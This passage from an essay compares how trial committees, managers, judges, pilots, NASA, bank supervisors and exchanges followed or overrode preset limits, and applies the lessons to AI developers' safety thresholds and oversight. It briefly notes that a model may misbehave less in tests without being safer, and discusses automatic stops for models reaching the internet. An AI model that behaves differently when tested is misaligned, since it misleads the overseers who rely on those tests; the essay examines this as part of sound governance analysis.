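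The arrhythmia trial shows another reason. By a simple calculation, the deaths in the preliminary report give a z of about 3.9. The trial did not use the five-look schedule in the table, but on that schedule 3.9 would cross the boundary at the second look, though not at the first. The boundary at the first look is very high to protect against premature claims of success. A committee that required the same value before stopping for harm would have to keep patients on a drug while they died at more than twice the usual rate.

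Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, who have all served on many monitoring committees, make a similar distinction in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). If doctors need long-term data to choose a treatment, and patients are in no serious danger while the trial continues, the three would set very strict boundaries for stopping early for benefit, or none at all. If one treatment clearly preserves life, they see serious ethical problems in assigning more patients to the other just to get a more precise estimate.

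The committee has considerable freedom, but its members should not benefit from the result, and the investigators have fixed the stopping boundary before anyone sees the data.

### The cost of stopping at a good moment

A trial that stops as soon as its results look good tends to stop when chance has inflated them. To measure this inflation, Bassler and colleagues matched 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had asked the same 63 questions without stopping early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to include.

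The relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so a lower figure means a larger benefit. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). A trial that stopped early would typically show a 43 percent reduction in risk if the other trials showed 20 percent, and a 29 percent reduction if they showed no benefit. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when combined.

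The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, meaning deaths or other outcomes the investigators were counting. After adjusting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found no significant difference in exaggeration between trials with and without a formal stopping rule. A stopping rule limits how often a useless drug passes, but it doesn't make the estimate of a drug's effect accurate when the drug does pass.

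Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison was circular, because trials stop early only if their results are unusually good, so comparing them with the rest will always show a difference. Goodman and colleagues added that trials with stopping rules give nearly unbiased estimates on average, and that excluding the stopped trials from a review would itself bias the results.

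Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients, and by chance half of the trials show 15 and the other half show 5. The trials that show 15 stop early. Comparing them with the trials that continued greatly overstates how much early stopping exaggerates the benefit, because their results are three times as large as those of the other trials but only 1.5 times the true effect. The average across all the trials is correct, but a doctor who reads only a trial that stopped early still sees a benefit of 15 when the true figure is 10.

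Bassler and colleagues had also compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, which gave a ratio of 0.85. In their reply, they said the true ratio might be either figure or somewhere in between. Ellenberg and colleagues accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate the effect. They pointed out that statisticians can correct for this, though researchers do so less often than they should.

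The remaining dispute is mostly about whose interests come first. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute defended early stopping in cancer trials because it gets effective treatments to patients sooner. In a trial of adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy for oesophageal cancer, 30 percent of the patients who received both were alive after three years, compared with none of the others. When the difference is that large, its exact size hardly matters. It matters more when a treatment is expensive or has serious side effects, or when other treatments exist. In those cases, according to the reply, stopping early on few events is ethically problematic.

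### People against formulas

When people make the same kind of decision thousands of times, researchers can check whether departing from a rule improves the results. They cannot check this for a single trial whose committee departed from a stopping boundary, because nobody can rerun the trial.

The oldest evidence compares people with formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Each study compared professionals' judgements with predictions from a fixed formula or table using the same data. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The professionals did relatively worse when the data included a clinical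 interview, where one might expect personal judgement to help.

These studies don't test what happens when someone sees the formula's answer and decides whether to follow it. Comparing accuracy alone can also obscure differences in caution. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that doctors and rules probably differed in diagnosis because they used different cutoffs, so the better method depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

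### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but still let them hire anyone they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

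The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. The firms paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Workers hired with the test also stayed substantially longer than those hired without it.

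Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over anyone with a better rating. The workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even when the applicants had similar ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions did not go with higher output, so the managers were not accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

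The study did not experimentally give some managers discretion and withhold it from others. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues ran further checks on this problem, and the pattern held across various specifications. The pattern shows that managers' exceptions were often mistaken or biased, but some may still have been good.

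### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how many people improve on a rule, using 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They released 54 percent of the defendants the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12 percent of those it would have released.

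Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free, so it is hard to say whether detention was a mistake. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who worked in rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers extrapolated from these lenient judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that strictness alone would not make a judge look more accurate.

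Among released defendants, the overrides raised the share who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The second figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. However, 15.9 percent of the defendants the judges released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released, so on average the judges detained people who were less risky than those they released.

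The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They did better because they made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Years of experience did not predict who did well, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

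The skill appears to be real, because judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half (correlation 0.64 after allowing for noise). The conclusion also held when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crimes, or weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges don't seem to have been pursuing a different legitimate aim. But a court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would have trouble choosing them, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

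A recommendation can also change decisions by changing who gets the blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright attributes this to judges receiving less blame for a bad outcome when they follow the algorithm. A written rule might protect an AI company's staff in the same way, since a manager who halts a training run can point to the rule instead of defending a personal decision.

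### What applies to AI releases

The statistics of repeated looks apply to a developer that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a safety test has a 20 percent chance of passing a dangerous model. After each failure, the developer makes changes that don't fix the problem and tests again, then releases the model after its first pass. If the tests are independent, the model has a 67 percent chance of passing within five attempts. The developer could prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance, requiring a stricter result when it allows more of them, and publishing the failures along with the pass.

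Trials that stop when their results look good overestimate the drug's effect. A developer that improves its safeguards until they score well enough will tend to overestimate their effectiveness for the same reason. A fresh test after the decision, but before release, would give a less biased estimate.

The arrhythmia trial shows that improving an indicator can fail to reduce the danger it is meant to track. Doctors had a sound biological reason to treat extra beats as a sign of danger, but the treatment to remove them killed people. A model that misbehaves less in tests may likewise not be safer, as METR pointed out about future versions of Sol. The trial could reveal the error because it had a placebo group and counted deaths. An AI developer has no comparable group for a catastrophe, and the first event it could count might be the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

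Medical committees are also a model for having independent people see the results first. At OpenAI, the group that advises on safeguards consists of the company's own leaders, who know how a bad result would affect a launch. None of these studies measured how much independence improves a committee's decisions, so the case for independence rests more on the obvious conflict of interest than on data.

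The evidence on overrides is harder to apply to AI. The hiring test was built from the records of earlier workers and the bail score from those of earlier defendants, so both rules contained knowledge that no single manager or judge had. Nobody can derive a threshold for engineered pandemics this way. An AI developer's threshold is only an earlier judgement by experts, so the studies can't show that following it would be better than deciding later. They do give reason to distrust an override based on a general impression, and to ask what specific fact the rule left out.

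A developer also can't learn from experience whose overrides to trust. The average judge in the bail study decided about 610 cases, which was seldom enough to assess an individual judge. OpenAI and Anthropic together disclosed a dozen decisions in 19 months. At that rate, they would need about 80 years to reach 610. If a company holds back a model, no one finds out whether it would have caused harm, and similar models aren't randomly assigned to strict and lenient developers.

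AI companies do make some smaller decisions often enough to study. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff repeatedly decide whether a security alert is false, and a later investigation can usually establish whether they were right. If the company recorded who dismissed each alert and why, it could compare those decisions with a rule that always pauses the run, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm. It would also have to investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts, because otherwise it would find only the mistakes that led to a visible incident.

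## How pilots, launch managers, bank supervisors and exchanges have followed their limits

Airline crews, launch managers, bank supervisors and stock exchanges all work under limits set in advance, and their records show whether they stopped when they reached them. Crews obey one of their most important limits about 3 percent of the time. Exchanges always obey theirs because the stop is automatic, though China abandoned its version within a week. US bank supervisors mostly followed their rule, but it did little to reduce the losses it was meant to prevent.

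### Landing from an unstable approach

Airlines require an aircraft to be stable by a set height as it descends to land. Stable means on the right path, at the right speed and not sinking too fast, with wheels and flaps set for landing. Guidelines from the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, set the height at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft isn't stable at that height, or becomes unstable below it, the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

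This is a tripwire in the strict sense. The crew can read most of the values off their instruments, and most policies require a go-around if even one is outside its limit. But Blajev and Curtis (2017) reported for the foundation, in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, that crews abandon only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, so 400 out of every 10,000 should end in a go-around, but only about 12 do. A couple of airlines said their crews complied nearly every time, so the low rate isn't inevitable.

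About 65 percent of aircraft accidents happen during approach and landing. A study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, concluded that going around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) could have prevented 83 percent of them. Blajev and Curtis admit that such studies are somewhat subjective.

They don't give the share of unstable approaches that end badly, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Unstable approaches are 4 percent of the total but came before 48 percent of landing excursions, so a landing from an unstable approach is about 23 times as likely to end off the runway as one from a stable approach. The risk is still very small. If one landing in a million ends in an excursion (an illustrative figure), the rate after an unstable approach is about one in 80,000. A pilot who made 10,000 approaches and continued 388 unstable ones would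 have about a 0.5 percent chance of an excursion from any of them, so almost every pilot who breaks the rule learns from experience that nothing happens.

Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. They randomly assigned pilots who had both continued an unstable approach and gone around in the past five years to recall one of the two events. Pilots recalling a go-around rated the risk from the instability 4.2 on a six-point scale, while those recalling a landing rated it 2.4. Neither group reported much pressure from the company to land. Pilots who continued reported somewhat more pressure from colleagues, and fewer than half expected a reprimand. In hindsight, they tended to agree that they should have gone around.

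These answers come from memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. The pilots who continued also called their company's criteria unrealistic, but that view alone probably doesn't explain much about their decision, because in the randomly assigned groups the two sets of pilots agreed with company policy almost equally.

Managers were badly informed about compliance. Of the 128 in a second survey, only 34 were willing to estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20 percent. Many airlines' monitoring programmes flag an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, even though the crew must go around if it breaks any one. Managers who rely on such a programme never see many of the violations, and crews may reasonably conclude that nobody objects to them.

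Going around has its own dangers. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, if crews always went around when the limit required it, there would be 40 such outcomes per 10,000 approaches instead of about one, so crews may sometimes be right to ignore the limit. But once a crew has learned to ignore it when it is too strict, they no longer have an agreed limit for approaches that really are dangerous.

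Blajev and Curtis therefore want to change the limits so that crews will follow them. Pilots in the survey thought an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. The new rules could set separate heights for path and for speed and rate of descent, and be stricter when the runway is short or slippery. They could also give crews limited discretion. For example, if the policy requires a go-around unless the aircraft touches down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, a crew landing on a long, dry runway might extend the limit to ten seconds. The whole crew would have to agree to this before starting the descent, and the runway would have to exceed the required length by a set margin.

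This settles the decision before the temptation arises, much as a medical committee fixes its stopping boundary before seeing the data. Blajev and Curtis also recommend automatic alerts, compliance targets, and a non-punitive follow-up whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. The foundation's reviewers wanted a trial before adopting the new limits, and NASA has since studied the question in *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*. Crews would plausibly respect limits closer to their own judgement, but the surveys can't show this.

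### Challenger's launch constraint

Pilots break their limit without asking anyone, whereas a NASA manager waived one through an official procedure. The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. From December 1982, NASA classed these seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle. When engineers took apart a booster from an April 1985 flight, they found that gas had eroded the second O-ring in a nozzle joint, so the first must have failed.

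In July 1985 NASA responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred the next flight and all later ones until someone resolved the problem or recorded a reason to fly anyway. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had both imposed such constraints and regularly waived them. Six missions flew under the constraint before Challenger's final flight.

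Mulloy's superiors did not know about the waivers, so they could not question them. Jesse Moore, who headed the final readiness review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and then waived constraints, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported from the Commission's findings. None of the paperwork for the chain of reviews mentioned them. Senior officials knew about the O-ring erosion from a briefing in August 1985, but they did not know that it was formally a reason to stop. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking records listed the problem as closed, although nobody had fixed the joint.

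On a call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal the joints. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Mulloy and a senior colleague at Marshall objected strongly. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers, and returned to recommend launching.

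NASA normally made the contractor show that a launch was safe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that on this call they instead had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. They couldn't, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Under the usual burden of proof, the same lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. On the call, people discussed flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched in warm weather, so temperature seemed to explain little. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four launches below 65 degrees but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be less than a 0.5% chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage.

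Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

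### Normalisation of deviance, and an objection to it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had followed NASA's procedures closely, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, found that the seal still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next flight against that record instead of the original design, so slightly worse damage looked like a small change.

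Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People in an organisation come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal because they have accepted it before without disaster. In her account, the waivers were a routine part of preparing a flight rather than acts of defiance, and engineers who objected in January 1986 had themselves accepted earlier flights with damaged seals. Blajev and Curtis use her idea to explain how landing from an unstable approach became ordinary.

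Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. The engineers closest to the joint did not regard the danger as normal on the night before the launch. Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could cost lives. The engineers recommended against launching, and managers with more authority and more to lose from a delay overruled them.

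Evidence supports Vaughan's explanation for the 1985 waivers, which caused no open conflict, and Perrow's for the call on 27 January, which involved one. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If standards drift without anyone noticing, an outsider should regularly compare current practice with the original limit. If managers overrule people who have noticed, those people need the authority to stop a launch.

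The Rogers Commission said that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. By then, the launch constraint only required a manager to write down why the shuttle could fly.

### Closing banks before they run out of money

US bank supervisors in the 1980s had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 study by the Government Accountability Office, concluded that supervisors should have taken stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. Congress responded that year with a rule called *Prompt corrective action* in the U.S. Code. Its stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at "the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund.

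The rule's indicator is capital, roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $95 million in debts has $5 million in capital, and can lose that much before its depositors are at risk. These were the levels when GAO reviewed the rule in 2011:

| Category | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of average total assets |
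|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 is the capital that absorbs losses most reliably. Risk-weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value. A bank must meet every ratio to be in one of the top two categories. Since 2015, regulators have required more Tier 1 capital and added a separate ratio for common equity, the part that belongs to ordinary shareholders.

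The duties increase as capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital. Supervisors must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. They may take another course if the deposit insurer agrees that it would better serve the law's purpose, but they must justify that choice again after another 90 days.

GAO (2007) found that bank supervisors generally followed the rule by identifying undercapitalised banks, demanding plans, and closing or selling those that couldn't recover. But the economy was strong and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, so the rule wasn't severely tested until the financial crisis.

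GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracks the 569 banks that fell below the capital limits between 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. Of the rest, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 30 had recovered.

The median loss to the fund was 27.7 percent of a failed bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without first triggering the rule. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that raised capital early to avoid the rule. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks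 often kept extra capital to avoid triggering it.

### Why capital moved too late

Supervisors must close a bank once the tangible equity in its accounts falls to 2 percent of assets, which in principle should leave enough to repay the depositors. A typical loss of 28 percent means the assets were worth far less than their recorded value. Part of the loss comes from closing the bank and selling its assets quickly, but much of it existed before the ratio fell, because unpaid loans don't reduce a bank's capital until the bank records the loss.

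Other warning signs appeared sooner. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1.0 percent at healthy ones. GAO built a statistical model that also used earnings, easily sold assets and unstable funding. Its early 2008 estimates of the risk of failure over the next year averaged about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

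Supervisors already had much of this information. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Supervisors could have acted during that time, but the rule did not yet require them to. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures.

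GAO recommended that regulators consider further triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. But an earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks, and forcing them to cut lending or raise money has costs. Federal regulators told GAO that the existing duty to close a bank helped state supervisors resist pressure to keep it open, and that the 90 days gave buyers time to inspect its assets, which raised their bids.

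The bank failures of 2023 made the timing problem more acute. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised under the rule until it collapsed. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but accounting rules let it keep many of them on its books at cost. By the end of 2022 the unrecorded losses on those bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to take their money out quickly. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

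A 90-day deadline does not help when a run takes two days. Signature Bank and First Republic also failed that spring while rated well capitalised. The FDIC initially estimated that the three failures would cost the fund about $35 billion, more than half of what over 300 failures had cost it in the earlier crisis. GAO had reported in 2011 that banks with sudden funding problems often failed before the rule applied. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review in April 2023 that supervisors had seen weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made it fix them fast enough. GAO had made a similar criticism of supervisors in 1991 and 2011.

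### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

An exchange's circuit breaker stops all trading when a share index falls by a set amount. The index is exact and responds to prices immediately, and nobody has to decide whether to obey the limit. The pause is meant to give traders time to raise money, check rumours and reconsider.

China's version took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent it stopped for the rest of the day. On the first afternoon the index fell 5 percent, and its loss reached 7 percent about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of opening. About two minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent and the market closed for the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening,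 after four trading days.

A likely reason is that traders rushed to sell before the limit closed the market. Suppose an investor has to sell shares today to repay a loan. Being locked in overnight would cost him 3 percent on average, and selling now rather than waiting for a better price would cost him 0.5 percent. He should sell now if he thinks the chance of a closure is above one in six. His sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a closure for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect.

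In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model a market in which a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as the market nears its limit, so the market becomes more likely to reach it. The evidence from real markets is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. The effect is hard to isolate because a sharply falling market would approach any limit quickly, even if nobody knew the limit was there.

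The United States had a similar experience much earlier. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading for half an hour. About 25 minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached the next limit, 550 points, which ended trading for the day. Regulators later widened the limits and expressed them as percentages. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the day at 20 percent.

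That version had its first real test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index fell by 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading halted for 15 minutes and then resumed. The fall never reached 13 percent, though the index closed down 12 percent on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended, but its members weren't disinterested, since they had helped to design and run the system.

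The distance between the limits probably explains much of the contrast. In China, the limit for a short pause was only two percentage points below the limit for closing the market, while in the United States the gap was 13 points. A US trader who saw the index fall 7 percent could be fairly confident of being able to sell later that day. But Chinese share prices also swing more from day to day, which made a 5 percent limit much easier to reach, and the Federal Reserve was taking large steps to support US markets in March 2020.

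### What the four records have in common with AI, and what they don't

| | Unstable approaches | Challenger | US banks | Stock exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people meet the limit | About 4% of approaches | Every flight from July 1985 | 569 banks in under five years | Twice in four days in China; four days in March 2020 in the US |
| How soon the indicator moves | At once | After a flight, when engineers inspect the boosters | Often after the bank is beyond rescue | At once |
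| Who pays for stopping | The airline, in time and fuel | NASA and its contractor, in delay | The bank's owners | Traders who wanted to sell |
| Who can waive the limit | The crew, in private | One project manager | Supervisors, for a limited time and with the FDIC's agreement | Nobody on the day |
| Result | About 3% compliance | Repeated waivers | Mostly followed, with heavy losses anyway | Always followed; dropped in China, kept in the US |

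Crews and launch managers met their limits often, so they could get used to crossing them. An AI developer rarely reaches a capability threshold, so it has fewer chances to form that habit or to learn whether its limit is sensible. A short run of harmless exceptions could mislead it badly. If each exception carried a 1 percent chance of disaster, a company could make 20 and still have an 82 percent chance of avoiding one. Habits are more likely to form around security alerts and odd behaviour in tests, which staff see far more often. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff treated a disabled server as a local fault and resumed the evaluations.

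AI developers can also get earlier warning than bank supervisors, because they can test for a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, whereas bank capital falls after the damage is done. But capital has a standard definition, and supervisors can inspect the accounts. Developers' tests are less settled, and an evaluation that takes two weeks may be too slow for a model that staff are already using. Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying on one measure, because a company can be comfortably inside the limit for one danger while another grows.

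Pilots seldom abandon a landing when their limits call for it, even though doing so uses only a few minutes and some fuel. An AI developer that stops may lose weeks of work and part of its lead. An exchange's circuit breaker stops every trader at once, so nobody loses ground to a rival who keeps trading, but a developer that follows its own rule stops alone. In banking, the supervisor who decides when to close a bank doesn't bear the owners' losses, and supervisors were still slow to act. An AI developer has to make that decision itself and also bear the loss.

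AI developers most resemble NASA in who can waive a limit, because their own leaders apply the rule and can rewrite it. Mulloy, however, had superiors who could have overruled him if his waivers had reached them. A developer could provide similar oversight by requiring every waiver to go to its board and an outside reviewer before work continues. It could also keep the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for security alerts.

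The automatic stop that OpenAI had set up by November 2026 for models that reach the internet works more like a circuit breaker. Software can detect an outside connection about as reliably as an exchange can measure a fall in prices. Software can't yet judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so people will have to make that decision for some time. A team that expects a limit to halt its training run also has a reason to finish early, just as Chinese traders had a reason to sell before trading halted. This incentive is strongest if the rule goes straight from no restriction to a long stop.
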